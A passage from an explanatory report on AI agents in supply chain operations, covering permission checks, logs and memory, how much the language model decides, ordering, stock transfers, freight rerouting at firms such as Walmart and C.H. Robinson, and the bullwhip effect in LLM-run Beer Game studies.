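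Before the agent acts, software checks its permissions. In *o9's Approach to Responsible AI*, Rao writes that each o9 agent has its own identity and limited access, and that the platform checks every use of a tool before it happens. Some limits are absolute, such as a ban on binding commitments without explicit approval. Other cases, such as an unusually large action or one with little evidence behind it, go to a person for review. A permission check compares a stock transfer with the company's rules but does not verify the actual stock, so a transfer based on last night's figures can pass even if the stock has since changed.

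It also matters whether the company puts an agent's limits in ordinary code or in prompts, the written instructions to the LLM. An LLM can misread or ignore a prompt, while a limit in code blocks the transfer whatever the LLM writes. Blue Yonder's *Meet Your AI Partners* also lists five parts of an agent, but it includes safety guardrails among the things prompts are supposed to enforce. Blue Yonder also lets customers set limits on what agents do, so prompts are probably not its only protection.

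Finally, the agent writes the transfer to the system of record. A typical failure at this step is a duplicate order. The agent sends an order for 1,820 boxes, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent sends the order again. DC1 then ships 3,640 boxes and is left with 1,120, or 1.6 weeks of supply, so the shortage has moved to DC1. The usual remedy is to give each action a unique reference number, so that the receiving system can recognise the second request as a repeat.

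### Logs, memory and learned rules

A useful log lets someone reconstruct the decision months later. Rao's version records the data the agent used, the rules the platform checked, the solver and its settings, the result and any approvals. o9 keeps this log separate from the explanation it gives to executives. This is sensible because an LLM writes the explanation and can misdescribe the calculation convincingly. The log should store the input values themselves, because if it only points to the stock table, an investigator will find the current count instead of the one the agent used.

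The agent can also learn from what happened. An LLM retains nothing between calls, so an agent's memory is information that other software saves and supplies later. Blue Yonder distinguishes short-term memory, for the task in progress, from long-term memory, which lasts for the agent's lifetime. It says its agents remember every decision, outcome and constraint. For example, if DC3 turned away a truck because it accepts deliveries only in the morning, an agent with long-term memory could book a morning slot next time.

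Memory can also preserve mistakes. The agents in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* write short notes to themselves, which the software adds to the next period's prompt. In one test, demand varied randomly around 100 units. After a period with demand of 145, which was high but not extraordinary, the LLM wrote a note that demand had shifted upwards, and forecast 145–150 for the next period. Demand was 115, then 89, 102, 73 and 63. Two periods after writing the note, the LLM lowered its estimate to about 113 but didn't drop the idea that demand had shifted. Because of the note, the LLM started every later decision from the conclusion that demand had shifted, rather than from a list of past demand with one high number in it.

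o9 also collects planners' reasons for accepting, rejecting or changing recommendations, along with the effects on service, stock and profit margins, and uses them to revise rules and thresholds. This can capture knowledge that exists nowhere else in the company's data. For example, a planner may know that a certain customer always orders late, and once the platform has a rule for it, the company keeps that knowledge after the planner leaves.

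But a wrong or temporary override can become a rule in the same way. Suppose a planner rejects three transfers from DC1 to DC3 because DC3's dock is under repair, and gives the reason as "DC3 can't receive". The platform turns this into a rule against sending stock from DC1 to DC3. The dock reopens, but the rule remains, and DC3 keeps running out of stock. Because the rule blocks these transfers, the company also gets no evidence that they would now succeed.

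o9 puts new rules through change control, which means that the company keeps track of versions and changes them deliberately. This helps if the reviewer knows about the dock. An expiry date on each rule would help even if the reviewer did not. The company could also compare the results of overrides with what the original recommendation would have achieved, as AB InBev does with forecasts, before it lets any of them become permanent.

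### How much the language model decides

The LLM can have very different amounts of responsibility within the same nine steps. In one design, it receives the manager's question with a few reports, works out why DC1 has too much stock, picks a quantity and proposes the transfer. In the other, it only turns the question into a precise problem and explains the answer that conventional software finds.

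o9 calls its version of the second design 10-80-10. The LLM does the first 10% of the work and the last 10%, and the 80% in between falls mainly to what Rao calls symbolic AI, which is software that works with explicit rules and relationships. He contrasts this with typical agents, in which he thinks the LLM does about 80% of the work. These percentages are the vendor's description of its design, not a measurement. Rao does not specify whether they are shares of time, computing or decisions.

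The middle part relies on a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. o9's has four layers. In the washing powder case, one layer holds the plans, stock and limits for DC1 and DC3. A second records who decided to send so much powder to DC1, and on what assumptions. A third contains rules learned from earlier cases, and the fourth runs the forecasts and the optimiser, recalculating only what has changed. The design depends heavily on how well the company maintains the graph. If DC3's capacity is out of date, the optimiser will use the old number.

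Using an LLM as a translator predates the current agents. *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (2025) describes OptiGuide, which used GPT-4 to turn users' questions into expressions for an optimiser, and reports that it was over 90% accurate in Microsoft's cloud business. *Reliable LLM-Powered Decision Engines for Large-Scale Supply Chain Operations* (2026) proposes a strict version in which the solver makes every final decision and software validates every number the LLM supplies.

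*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* offers some evidence for the translator design. Its agent collected the parameters in conversation and passed them to conventional algorithms. Inventory costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o held the conversation and chose the ordering policy itself. Giving GPT-4o the correct parameters did not significantly improve its results, so its main weakness was in the calculation, not in understanding the business. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The study also used a smaller LLM, trained on 66 people's answers, to simulate the managers in these conversations.

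*AI Agents for Inventory Control* tested newer models, comparing four methods in 1,320 simulated cases. It scored each method by its profit as a share of an ideal that no real company could reach. With Gemini 3 Flash, the ordering formula alone scored 0.445 and the LLM alone scored 0.494. When the LLM estimated demand and the formula set the order, the score was 0.501. The best method, at 0.538, had the formula recommend an order and the LLM make the final decision.

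Letting the LLM forecast and the formula calculate worked best when delivery times were fixed. But when delivery times varied and a quarter of orders never arrived, that method scored only 0.218, compared with 0.385 when the LLM could override the formula. This was mostly because the formula kept counting lost shipments as stock on order, which a better forecast could not fix.

However, the LLM was bad at adjusting to costs. When running out of stock cost the same as holding an extra unit, the LLM alone had stock left over in 74% of periods. When running out cost 19 times as much, it should have held far more stock, but the share of periods with stock left over rose only to 76%. With the formula, that share rose from 47% to 60%.

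These results support letting an optimiser set quantities, but they do not support limiting the LLM to translation. An LLM that also checks the optimiser's inputs, and can point out that a shipment is three weeks late, is valuable when the optimiser's assumptions fail. A company could also add a rule that removes overdue shipments from the stock on order. That would fix this problem, but the LLM or a planner would still need to find the next unexpected one.

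### Same inputs, same answer

The choice of design also affects whether a decision is repeatable. Gurobi designed its widely used optimiser to give the same result every time from the same inputs, on the same computer and software version. However, a time limit can stop the search at a slightly different point from one run to the next, and changing the order of the constraints can change the result. IBM makes similar guarantees for its optimiser, CPLEX, but notes that when two plans are equally good, a different computer may pick the other one.

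LLMs are less consistent. They normally choose each word partly at random, but a customer can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. The answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

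The answers differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and the order depends on the batch size, which varies with how busy the service is. An agent's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. Thinking Machines modified the software so that all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the modified version took 42 seconds to do what the standard version did in 26.

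Most such differences are harmless, like the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. But a small difference in how an agent frames a problem can change an order. If the agent interprets "this month" as the calendar month in one run and as the past 30 days in another, the optimiser will correctly solve two different problems and may recommend different transfers. The 10-80-10 design reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the LLM still frames the problem. Saving and reusing the framed problem would make the rest of the process repeatable.

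A repeatable answer can still be wrong. The formula that counted 936 units on order would recommend buying nothing every time. But an engineer could rerun it, find the lost shipments and confirm that a correction worked. Testing an LLM takes more effort. For one experiment, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* ran the formula once per case and the method with an LLM 100 times to average out the variation in its results.

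### Several agents on one case

Blue Yonder describes its agents' work as a loop of four stages: see, analyse, decide and act. In the first stage, an agent watches for changes that trigger its work and gathers some of the data it needs. It then frames the problem and looks for the cause. To decide, it calculates and compares possible responses and chooses one. In the last stage, it checks its permissions, then either writes the change within the customer's limits or submits it for approval. It keeps the results in memory for the next round.

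Moving washing powder from DC1 to DC3 could involve several of these agents. According to ABI Research's *Blue Yonder Unveils AI Agents*, the inventory agent finds mismatches between supply and demand, looks for their causes and suggests fixes such as another source of supply. The logistics agent could then plan the truck's route, while the warehouse agent works out how many people DC1 needs to load it.

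Blue Yonder runs all its agents on one shared set of data, with a single "orchestrator" to coordinate them. Because the data is shared, the logistics agent does not have to work from an old copy of the inventory agent's figures, but the agents also share any errors. If the count at DC1 is wrong, no agent has a different figure that would reveal the mistake.

SAP (2026) describes a layered design in which people set goals and priorities, assistants coordinate the work, and agents carry it out. For example, a planner might ask the planning assistant to restore service at DC3, and the assistant would divide the job among agents that find the spare stock, compare the options and prepare the transfer. The logistics assistant would coordinate the warehouse and transport work. SAP (2026) also plans to let other companies' agents send requests to SAP's agents, so a request could come from software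 the customer does not control.

Dividing the work among agents makes each agent's job simpler and lets a company give each one narrower permissions. But an agent can misread an instruction at any handoff. For example, the planning agent may request space for 1,820 boxes, and the logistics agent may book space for 1,820 pallets. If each handoff were right 98% of the time and errors were independent, a chain of five handoffs would be right about 90% of the time. Passing instructions in fixed fields, with a number and a unit, is safer than passing them in sentences.

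Two agents can also claim the same stock. While the inventory agent is arranging to send 1,820 boxes to DC3, another agent may promise 500 of them to an online customer. Both agents read the same accurate figure, and both actions are within the rules. The system of record can prevent the conflict by reserving the boxes for whichever request arrives first and rejecting the other. The agent whose request was rejected then has to start again with the new stock figure.

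## Placing orders, moving stock and rerouting freight

When two agents claim the same boxes, the agent whose request fails can start again at no cost, because nothing has moved. A successful request is also cheap to undo at first. Once a supplier has loaded a truck or a ship has sailed, the company has to pay for a second journey, pay a fee or accept the mistake. How long a request stays cheap to undo depends on the action.

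| Action | Main inputs | Basic rule | Point of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering from a supplier | Inventory position, target, pack size, minimum order | Order up to the target, in a quantity the supplier sells | Usually when the supplier confirms the order |
| Moving stock | Stock and likely sales at both places, profit margin, transport cost | Move the goods if the extra expected profit exceeds the cost | When the truck leaves |
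| Rerouting freight | Chance and cost of a delay, price of another route | Reroute if the expected saving exceeds the extra cost | Partly when the carrier accepts the new booking, fully when the goods leave |

### Ordering from a supplier

The order-up-to policy called for 150 boxes of washing powder, but suppose the manufacturer sells only full pallets of 60 boxes and requires an order of at least four pallets. The software first rounds 150 up to three pallets, or 180 boxes, then raises the order to 240 to meet the minimum. The extra 90 boxes are less than a day's sales, so they do little harm.

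The order has brought the inventory position to 740. The next day, customers buy 100 boxes and the position falls to 640, 10 below the target. A program that applies the rule literally will place another minimum order of 240 boxes to cover a shortfall of 10. With a safety stock of 150, the company could wait a day or two, so it needs a rule for how large a shortfall justifies a minimum order. The minimum matters much more for products that sell slowly. At two boxes a day, 240 boxes would last four months.

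While an order exists only in the plan, the company can delete it at no cost. Once the company sends the purchase order, the supplier checks its stock and capacity and sends a confirmation, which may differ from the order. If the supplier confirms only 180 of the 240 boxes ordered, the agent has to reduce the quantity on order to 180. Otherwise the recorded inventory position stays 60 boxes too high, and the company will keep 60 fewer boxes than it intends until someone corrects the record.

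A buyer can often withdraw an unconfirmed order with a message. After confirmation, the supplier may refuse to cancel or charge a fee, especially if it has already bought materials or started production. The contract and the law determine when the order binds the buyer. Once the goods have shipped, the buyer can only keep them or arrange to send them back.

A typical ordering error comes from a wrong pack size. Suppose the product record treats each unit on the order as one box, but the supplier ships a case of 12. The company orders 240 units and gets 2,880 boxes, which raises its inventory position to 3,380 boxes, which is 27 days of sales above the target. A spending limit may not stop this order if the record also lists the price of one box as the unit price, because the software will check the cost of only 240 boxes against the limit.

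Washing powder doesn't spoil, so the cheapest remedy may be to order nothing until the excess has sold. If storage costs one cent per box per day and the warehouse has room, storing the excess will cost about $370 in total, probably less than trucking it back. But the supplier will receive a huge order and then none for almost a month. If the product were strawberries, the company would lose nearly everything it had paid for the excess.

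Ordering too little is harder to correct, because a second order can't recover the sales lost when customers found an empty shelf and went elsewhere.

### Automatic ordering at Alibaba

The Chinese online retailer Alibaba uses an algorithm to replenish stock automatically. According to *DeepStock* (2026), which describes the algorithm, by October 2025 it managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sold on its consumer platform. The paper's research team developed the algorithm, so it is not a planning platform bought from a vendor.

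Alibaba's system uses deep reinforcement learning, so it isn't an LLM either. In deep reinforcement learning, a program makes many decisions, gets a score for the results and gradually learns which decisions score well. Alibaba's score rewards the program for avoiding stockouts and for selling stock quickly, two aims that conflict. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a one-point fall in the stockout rate counts for about as much as selling stock two days sooner. Someone at Alibaba had to choose that weighting, and every automatic order depends on it.

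Standard versions of this method can produce orders that are hard to interpret. *DeepStock* therefore builds the idea of an order-up-to target into the algorithm. A second constraint ties the order to four measures of demand, so that a higher forecast leads to a larger order. These constraints make Alibaba's most advanced ordering system more like Tesco's. The version with both did best in Alibaba's offline tests, and beat a rival learning method on 55,000 90-day sequences of the company's data.

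Like AB InBev's touchless rate, the 100% figure doesn't establish a level of autonomy, because buyers could still approve the largest orders.

*Deep Inventory Management* (2022) reports promising results from an earlier trial, a 26-week deployment of a learned ordering policy for 10,000 products at one of the world's largest supply chains. The trial used the company's existing ordering system as the control, which makes it a much fairer comparison than the before-and-after figures from JD.com and AB InBev, and a better model for testing such systems.

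Companies can also buy automatic ordering, as Otto did. In 2017 the British grocer Morrisons adopted Blue Yonder's software to automate orders for 26,000 long-life products in all 491 stores, according to Chain Store Age's *Supermarket chain taps AI to improve automated replenishment* (2017). Long-life products are a sensible place to start because stores can usually sell any excess later.

### Moving stock between locations

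Suppose a retailer has 40 umbrellas in a shop where the weather has turned dry. Each umbrella earns a margin of $15 if it sells. The chance of selling each one is 0.1 in this shop and 0.6 in another shop where rain is forecast, and moving an umbrella costs $2. The expected gain from moving all 40 is

gain = units × [margin × (chance at destination − chance at origin) − transfer cost]

= 40 × [15 × (0.6 − 0.1) − 2] = $220

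If the umbrellas stay, the retailer can expect to earn 40 × 0.1 × $15 = $60. If they move, it can expect 40 × 0.6 × $15 = $360, minus $80 for transport, which leaves $280. The calculation assumes that an unsold umbrella is worth the same in either shop. A transfer then pays whenever it raises the chance of a sale by more than 2/15, or about 13 percentage points.

Transfers usually go wrong because a stock record is wrong, and the damage depends on which record it is. Suppose the rainy shop received 40 umbrellas yesterday but nobody scanned them. The shop will probably sell those first, so the chance of selling each of the 40 transferred umbrellas might be only 0.1, the same as at the origin. The retailer then loses the $80 it spent on transport.

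An error at the origin can be worse. If online customers have already bought the 40 umbrellas but the system hasn't reserved them, the chance of a sale at the origin is 1. Moving them would then earn $280 after transport, $320 less than the $600 they would earn if left there.

In a third case, the record shows 40 umbrellas, but thieves have taken 15. Moving the remaining 25 still gains $137.50 if transport still costs $2 each. But if nobody corrects the transfer order, the rainy shop's record will include 15 umbrellas that never arrive, and the ordering rule will order too few.

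With these numbers, if an unscanned delivery were the only possible error, the transfer would make money on average as long as the chance of a correct record was above 27%. If the only possible error were that customers had already bought the umbrellas, the chance would have to be above 59%. A retailer can therefore let an agent move cheap goods using fairly poor data and still make money on average.

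It may still be worth asking someone to count the umbrellas. If there is a 10% chance that they are already sold, checking saves an average of $32, well over the cost of a few minutes of a shop assistant's time. If the only risk is a 10% chance of an unscanned delivery, checking saves an average of $8 and may not be worth the time.

Until the truck leaves, the retailer can cancel the transfer for little more than the cost of unpacking. After that, bringing the umbrellas back costs another $80. In the case of the unscanned delivery, this would waste money, because the umbrellas are just as unlikely to sell in the dry town. If online customers are waiting for them, the return trip is worth making, because it raises the chance of a sale from 0.6 to 1, which is worth $240. The total loss falls from $320 to $160, which is the cost of the two journeys and can't be recovered.

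### Walmart's surplus stock

In Mexico City, Walmart's Self-Healing Inventory system automatically redirects surplus stock to the stores that need it most. Walmart (2025) reports savings of more than $55 million so far, but gives no period or comparison for that figure, so it is hard to know how much a simpler system, or a planner with a spreadsheet, would have saved.

The system seems to work at level 4, since Walmart describes the redirection as automatic and mentions no approval step. Walmart says the system redirects "supply", which may mean goods that have yet to reach a store. Redirecting a pallet still in a warehouse costs much less than collecting it from a store, and mistakes are easier to correct.

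In the same announcement, Walmart lists its "agentic AI" separately from the software that moves stock. The agentic tools let employees ask which products a store received too few of, and then suggest what to do next.

Walmart appears to have built Self-Healing Inventory itself. The company presents it as part of a strategy of building technology it can reuse across countries, but doesn't explicitly say who built it. Indira Uppuluri, who runs Walmart's supply chain technology, told Supply Chain Dive that the company had built a demand forecasting model entirely in-house. Walmart also uses outside LLMs, so it isn't independent of AI companies.

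Walmart gives people a larger role when conditions are unusual. Before a storm, simulations show planners where they might reposition stock or reroute shipments, and the planners decide, according to Walmart's *Moving Before the Storm* (2026). Online orders are the exception, because software automatically recalculates where each one should ship from. Uppuluri told CFO Dive (2026) about a similar arrangement for a sudden fire, in which systems propose actions and employees carry them out.

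This division makes sense because transfers differ in size and frequency. A surplus of umbrellas is a small problem that recurs every day, so each mistake is inexpensive and Walmart can learn from it. A hurricane may require Walmart to move thousands of pallets at once, using sales forecasts based on only a few similar storms. Online orders fall in between, because the software decides each order separately and can change its decision until the parcel leaves.

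Walmart Canada also has a "storm rerouting agent", which it developed after an ice storm in Montreal in March, when employees spent 12 to 14 hours rerouting trucks and rescheduling deliveries. Jeff McIntosh, the director of transportation, used AI coding tools to build the program, which compares ten-day weather forecasts with highway and ferry closures and data from freight companies. Walmart's *In Canada, Forecasts Can Shift Quickly* (2026) describes it as a tool for seeing trouble sooner, so McIntosh's team still does the rerouting. The earlier warning could be valuable in Newfoundland, where trucks depend on ferries and a cancellation leaves few alternatives.

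### Rerouting freight

Suppose a manufacturer is about to ship machine parts through a port that a strike may close. If the port closes, the delay will cost the manufacturer $60,000 in lost production. Sending the parts through another port adds $22,000 to the bill but avoids the risk. Rerouting pays if

chance of closure × 60,000 > 22,000

which means a chance above about 37%. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss from the closure is $30,000, and rerouting gains $8,000 on average. If it is 30%, the expected loss is only $18,000, and rerouting loses $4,000.

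The rule is simple, but its most important input, the chance of a strike, is a guess. An employee can correct a wrong stock record by counting the umbrellas, but nobody can look up the chance of a strike, and two sensible people could easily put it at 30% and 50%. The outcome of one case won't settle who was right. If the company reroutes at 50% and the port stays open, it has spent $22,000 unnecessarily, but the decision may still have been a good one. To find out whether an agent's estimates are accurate, the company has to record many of them and compare them with what happened.

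The costs are also less certain than they look. If the longer route delays the parts and that delay costs the factory $10,000, the total cost of rerouting is $32,000. Rerouting then pays only if the chance of closure is above 53%, so it is no longer worthwhile at the agent's estimate of 50%.

A rule that compares rerouting today with never rerouting also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the union will announce its decision tomorrow, when the other route will cost $30,000. If the chance of a strike is 50%, waiting costs $15,000 on average, compared with $22,000 for rerouting today. Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a strike is below 73%, as long as the other route still has space tomorrow. An agent that reroutes as soon as it receives a warning may therefore make the wrong choice, even if it has the probability right.

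A company commits to a new route in stages. If it has only asked for a price, it owes nothing. Once it books the new route and gives up its place on the first ship, it may have to pay a cancellation fee, and another customer may take the old place. After the ship sails with the parts, the company has few options until the next port. The American freight company C.H. Robinson says its customers' containers can spend 15 to 35 days at sea, so a mistake at this point can last for weeks.

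### C.H. Robinson's freight agents

C.H. Robinson arranges transport for other companies and reports one of the highest levels of automation in freight. For some customers it acts as a fourth-party logistics provider (4PL), meaning it runs their whole freight operation, including choosing carriers. In June, C.H. Robinson (2026) announced that its technology autonomously handled 92% of 4PL shipments by truck, ship, plane and train. The work includes creating orders, choosing carriers and routes, managing delivery, resolving exceptions and processing payment.

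C.H. Robinson built these agents itself and has 450 software engineers and data scientists. Its customers buy a freight service that uses the agents, rather than a planning platform whose agents they allow to book trucks. The company already has carrier contacts, shipping records and staff to step in when something goes wrong. A manufacturer that installs a vendor's agent may have to supply all three, so the 92% is weak evidence of what the manufacturer could achieve.

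The figure also covers only C.H. Robinson's 4PL division, which FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson's next AI step* describes as separate from the company's traditional freight brokerage. The company manages about 37 million shipments a year in total. In the same interview, the division's president, Jordan Kass, said a newer tool looks for savings. For example, if a customer sends three small loads to the same place every week, the tool might suggest a single full truck. This is a recommendation, and C.H. Robinson's *Lean AI Engineer* states that the tool doesn't replace human decision-making.

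The clearest account of the agents' work is about missed pickups. In less-than-truckload shipping, one truck collects goods from up to 20 customers, and it sometimes misses a pickup because the goods aren't ready or it is stuck in traffic. C.H. Robinson's employees used to check carriers' websites and make phone calls to find out what had happened. If they couldn't find out, they booked the shipment again, but when the second truck arrived, often the goods still weren't ready or another truck had already taken them.

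This is a typical freight error and, like the failed umbrella transfer, it happened because someone acted on a record that didn't match what was on the loading dock. One of the new agents calls the carrier to check, and another decides what to do next. C.H. Robinson (2026) reports that the agents now make 95% of these checks and that unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42%. This is a good use for an LLM because the missing fact is often known by someone who can be reached by phone. Much of the benefit comes from calling before sending a truck, since a call costs far less than a trip.

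C.H. Robinson also compared truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026. When AI handled the orders and appointments, shipments moved 11% faster on average, and on-time pickups were 7% better. C.H. Robinson (2026) calls these relationships statistically significant, but the agents may have received simpler orders, which would probably have gone more smoothly anyway. A fairer test would randomly assign similar orders to agents and employees.

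In October 2025 C.H. Robinson (2025) said that its systems "anticipate disruptions and reroute freight before delays occur". The results it has published since then mostly concern quotes, orders, appointments and pickups. They don't show how often an agent moved a shipment to avoid a disruption, or whether the port or road then closed. Comparing those decisions with what happened would show whether the agents' probabilities were accurate enough for decisions like the one about the machine parts.

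Customers have a larger role in the company's latest account, from November. *C.H. Robinson expands AI into ocean, air & customs* (Salivio, 2026) quotes Mike Short, the company's head of freight forwarding, as saying that customers can evaluate a new route, price or means of transport more quickly when plans change. By November the agents had produced more than 80,000 ocean and air quotes in two to three minutes each, whereas an ocean quote used to take two to three days.

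Quotes depend on many details. For a shipment from Shanghai, one agent works out which of two ports the customer means, because one is further away and the road to it has a toll. Another agent checks terminals' websites and emails for fee changes. Fast quotes could improve rerouting decisions, since the $22,000 in the example is only useful if it is still the price at booking. But ocean booking was only partly automated. The company's technology chief, Mike Neill, told Salivio there was "more work to do automating all the steps".

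### Can a company reverse an agent's action?

Blue Yonder describes its agents' actions in warehouse, transport and order management systems as "logged and reversible". The claim is plausible for the records in those systems and for goods still in the building, but it can't be true without qualification once the goods have left.

An agent's actions are easiest to reverse in warehouse systems. If it has reserved 40 umbrellas for a transfer, it can release them, and staff can reshelve any they have already packed. Reversal is slightly harder in order management. The agent can assign an umbrella to a different customer, but the first customer may already have an email promising delivery on Friday. In a transport system, the agent can cancel a booking, but the carrier decides whether to charge for it. Once the goods are on the road, bringing them back takes a second shipment, and the company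 should decide whether that is worth the money, as it did for the first.

Blue Yonder's claim doesn't cover the ERP system, so it excludes one of the hardest cases, a confirmed purchase order. A customer that connects an agent to its ERP system can't assume the claim applies there.

A log can help with all of these actions, but only if somebody reads it in time. Walmart's account of Self-Healing Inventory is set at 5:01 a.m., before the stores open. Suppose an agent orders a transfer at that hour, the truck leaves at six and a planner starts work at eight. The company could have cancelled the transfer almost free of charge before six, but by the time the planner reads the log, reversing it means paying for another truck.

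One remedy is to delay the commitment. If a truck doesn't leave until the evening, the agent can reserve the umbrellas at 5:01 and wait until the afternoon to release them for loading. The planner then has most of the day to object, which turns a level 4 action into a level 3 one with almost no downside. Purchase orders can often wait a few hours too, provided they reach the supplier before its daily deadline. Freight bookings are riskier to delay, because the price may rise or the last place on the ship may be taken while the agent waits.

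## How ordering errors spread through a supply chain

A planner who cancels a mistaken order before sending it keeps the error from spreading. Once the order reaches the supplier, it can distort the supplier's estimate of demand, because most suppliers can't see what shoppers buy and rely on the orders they receive. An unusually large order leads them to buy or make more. An error can therefore grow at each echelon, or stage of the supply chain, between the shop and the factory. The bullwhip effect is the growth of swings in orders as they pass from the customer towards the factory, and it happens whether or not the original order was a mistake.

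### From 30 boxes to 600

Suppose the retailer's software forecasts sales of 130 boxes of washing powder a day when the right figure is 100. An LLM could easily make this error after one busy day. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* describes an LLM that mistook a single high figure for a lasting rise in demand. With a lead time of 5 days and a safety stock of 150 boxes, the target rises from 650 to 800. The inventory position is still 500, so the order rises from 150 to 300. A 30% error in the forecast has doubled the order, because the target covers five days of sales and the software adds the whole increase to one order.

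The order goes to the manufacturer's warehouse, which gets its stock from the manufacturer's factory. Suppose both use the order-up-to policy with the same lead time and safety stock as the retailer. Both start with a forecast of 100 and an inventory position of 650, and both update their forecasts with the rule

new forecast = 0.2 × latest order + 0.8 × previous forecast

This is exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method. It also appears in the theoretical part of *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of ordering agents so far.

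When the order for 300 boxes arrives, the warehouse's forecast rises to 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140, and its target rises to 850. Its inventory position falls to 350 because it owes the retailer 300 boxes, so it orders 500 from the factory. The factory repeats the calculation and starts making 900.

| Who orders | If the retailer forecasts 100 | If the retailer forecasts 130 | Extra boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
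| Retailer | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Manufacturer's warehouse | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Factory (boxes to make) | 300 | 900 | 600 |

Orders grow even when the forecast is right, because 150 boxes is more than a normal day's 100 and the warehouse takes this as a sign of rising demand. The error makes the growth much worse. It doubles at each echelon, since the supplier has to replace the extra boxes and also raises its own target. In general,

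extra order passed on = extra order received × (1 + weight on the latest order × lead time)

which here is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. If the lead time were ten days, the error would triple at each echelon.

Now suppose a planner corrects the forecast the next morning. The retailer has too much on order, so it orders nothing that day, 50 boxes the day after and 100 a day from then on. The warehouse orders nothing for three days. The factory has already made 900 boxes, so it makes none for a week, even though shoppers have bought 100 boxes a day throughout.

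Long and colleagues derive a similar result for demand that varies at random. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how widely orders swing. In their model, after *k* echelons, the variance of orders is at least Γ^*k* times the variance of customer demand, where

Γ = 1 + 2*Lw* + 2*L*²*w*² / (2 − *w*)

Here *L* is the number of days of demand the target covers and *w* is the weight on the latest order. With *L* = 5 and *w* = 0.2, Γ is about 4.1, so orders at the third echelon vary at least 69 times as much as sales. The model allows negative orders to keep the mathematics simple, so real figures would differ.

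### Why orders swing

Hau Lee and colleagues identified four causes of the bullwhip effect in 1997, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026). One is updating forecasts from incoming orders. Another is batching. A retailer that sells 100 boxes a day but orders 700 every Monday gives its supplier one large order and then none for six days. Price changes have a similar effect, because a discount encourages the retailer to buy a month's supply at once. The last cause is rationing. If a supplier is filling only half of every order, a retailer that needs 100 boxes has a good reason to ask for 200, and the supplier can't tell how much of the increase is real.

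Two simulations suggest how much the forecasting method matters. Joo and colleagues ran an order-up-to policy with a fixed target, and the variance of its orders was only 1.06 to 1.19 times that of customer demand, even at the factory. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, ran an order-up-to policy that updated its forecast with a weight of 0.2, as in the washing powder example. Its orders varied about 6 times as much as demand at the retailer and 41 times as much at the far end of the chain. The simulations also differ in their delays and in what happens to unfilled orders, so forecasting doesn't explain the whole gap. A fixed target clearly helps keep orders stable while demand is steady, but somebody has to change it when demand really changes.

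People add to the problem by not fully counting what they have already ordered. Joo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed all four of Lee's causes and the effect persisted, partly for this reason. In earlier experiments by John Sterman, players gave stock on order only about 34% of the weight they gave stock on hand. A washing powder buyer who did this would count 68 of the 200 boxes in transit and order 282 instead of 150.

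### Language models play the Beer Game

Most of these experiments use the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory decides how many cases of beer to brew, and the other players decide how many to order. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk to each other, and deliveries take two weeks. In the version Long and colleagues used, a case in stock costs 0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Nothing else changes, so a well-run chain should settle down quickly.

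Long and colleagues replaced the four players with four agents running on the same LLM. Each agent saw its own stock, unfilled orders, latest delivery and incoming order, and replied with an order quantity. The team ran 30 games of 25 weeks with each of three LLMs, using identical instructions and customer demand every time.

| LLM | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
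|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Qwen-3 4B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, had the lowest costs. But its costs in its worst game were almost twice its average, and the other two had worst-game costs more than twice theirs. A company that tried one of these agents for a single season could easily overestimate or underestimate it.

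Long and colleagues compared AI agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams. Their main finding, that agents cut costs by up to 80%, comes from 20-week games in which the best agents' costs averaged 652 and the student teams' averaged 3,207. Those agents had a spending cap and information about current customer demand to help them. It is not entirely clear which LLM the study used, because the paper's text names Qwen-3 4B while its detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B.

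A few very costly games greatly raise the students' average. The 11 teams' costs range from 695.50 to 8,784.50, with a median of 1,735. Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team, which spent 208,920. Measured against the median instead of the average, the saving falls from 80% to 62%. Seven of the 11 teams spent less than GPT-5 mini, which averaged 2,142 without any help. The 25-week games have only six usable student results. They average about 6,240, although the paper gives 6,739, and the lowest is almost the same as Qwen-3 4B's mean.

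*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong et al., 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing LLMs with two earlier groups of human players. The average variance of orders was over 1,000 in both human groups, compared with 29 to 58 for the LLMs. The medians were much closer, at 20 and 31 for people and 12 to 23 for the LLMs. The typical team of LLM agents therefore orders only a little more steadily than the typical human team, and the large gap in the averages comes from occasional cases in which people's orders varied extremely.

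Students are a reasonable stand-in for managers, since earlier research that Long and colleagues cite found that the two groups get similar results in the Beer Game. Planners at work, however, have software that does the arithmetic. An order-up-to policy would be harder to beat than either group, and Long and colleagues don't report how one would have done.

### The same week, thirty times

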